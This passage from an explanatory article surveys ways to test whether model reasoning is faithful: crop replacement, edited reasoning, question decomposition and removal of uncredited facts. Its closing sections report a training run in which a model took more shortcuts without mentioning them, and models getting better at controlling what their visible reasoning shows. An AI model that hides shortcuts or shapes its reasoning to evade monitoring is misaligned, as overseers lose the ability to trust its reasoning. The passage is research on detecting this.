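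Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing each crop with a badly placed one and measuring the change in accuracy. DeepEyes lost 1.0 point, Pixel-Reasoner 1.6, and their own model 3.7. Only the 3.7-point drop was statistically significant on V* (p = 0.016), and it is a net loss of seven right answers out of 191.

Their test may underestimate dependence because it keeps the model's written text fixed. If the model has already written that the slippers are blue, it can read the colour from that text, even if it originally got the colour from the crop. Hou and colleagues' test avoids this problem by letting the model continue from the replaced crop.

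Both tests differ from changing a step in a module network, where deleting a dog from find's output implies a particular new answer. A crop full of noise implies no answer, so a sensible model should look at the original photograph again, and its answer will then probably stay the same. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the model ignored the crop or recovered from losing it. A convincing crop of the same slippers in red would be more informative, because it would imply the answer "red" and the investigator could count how often the model gave it.

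### Editing and removing written steps

Judge models can also score written reasoning. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had a judge model separate the steps that describe the picture from those that only draw inferences, then decide whether each description was accurate. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with people on which steps were descriptions (a correlation of 0.93) but less closely on whether the descriptions were accurate (0.69). Uppaal and colleagues call the accuracy of these descriptions "visual faithfulness", but like module-wise faithfulness, it measures whether the steps are correct. They note that a model can go directly from its internal representation of the picture to the answer and write the reasoning as a justification.

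*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced a way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues adapted this test for the cropping models. They had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the written reasoning, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options, and change every mention to match. They left the crops unchanged.

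Accuracy on V* fell by 13.1 points for DeepEyes, 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner and 17.8 for Liu and colleagues' model. Replacing the crops caused much smaller losses, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on text. But the inserted mistake was meant to support a wrong option, so if DeepEyes had always followed its edited reasoning, its accuracy should have fallen from 89.0% to far below the observed 75.9%. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have checked the picture and corrected the mistake.

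#### Answering from sub-answers

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate conversation, and compose the final answer from the sub-answers. This restores some of the structure of a module network, because each part receives limited information and passes on a readable result.

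Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that the model sees the whole question when it chooses the sub-questions, so a fact it never mentions can still influence which ones it chooses.

Their own method removes such facts. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the new woman 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason. The method handles such a case in four steps:

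1. A second model lists the facts in the question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. The first model answers and explains its answer.
3. The second model identifies the facts that the explanation doesn't credit and deletes them from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and this becomes the final answer.

Subramanian and colleagues similarly hid the words that a module wasn't supposed to use. With either method, researchers can block a leak without first showing that it exists.

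Luo and colleagues changed each fact in turn and recorded how much the model's distribution of answers moved and how often the explanations credited that fact. Their score is the correlation between these two measurements, so it is high when the facts that most affect the answers are also the ones the explanations credit most often.

They first tested questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user likes option B. Removing uncredited facts raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for the model Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this is built in, since each question had only two parts, the hint and everything else, and the method deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't credit. The results were less clear on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias:

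| Model | No change | Answer from sub-answers | Remove uncredited facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap in every row. Removal helped Qwen3.5-9B least, probably because its explanations credited different facts each time it answered. The second model then deleted different facts on different runs, which created new inconsistencies. Removal also can't help when an explanation credits a fact that had no effect.

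This correlation measures whether the answer depends on the facts that the explanation mentions, not whether it depends on the written steps. A model could mention the right facts in an explanation that played no part in its decision.

### When training changes what the steps show

Any score for displayed steps can become a training target, as in CodeV and FaithEyes. The effect depends on what the model can change to improve the score. A crop is cut from the photograph, so it can show slippers only if the model finds them there. Written reasoning isn't constrained in this way, and a model can improve its score by leaving something out.

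In October 2026, Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. These were shortcuts around a task, unlike the misread concepts that researchers call reasoning shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

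Some models may not need to write out the steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

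A module network can't answer without running its program, so there are always step outputs to score. A current model may skip the steps on some questions and write steps it didn't need on others. An investigator should therefore report how many answers included steps and how accurate the model is when it has to answer without them. If accuracy is nearly the same either way, even perfectly correct steps are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.
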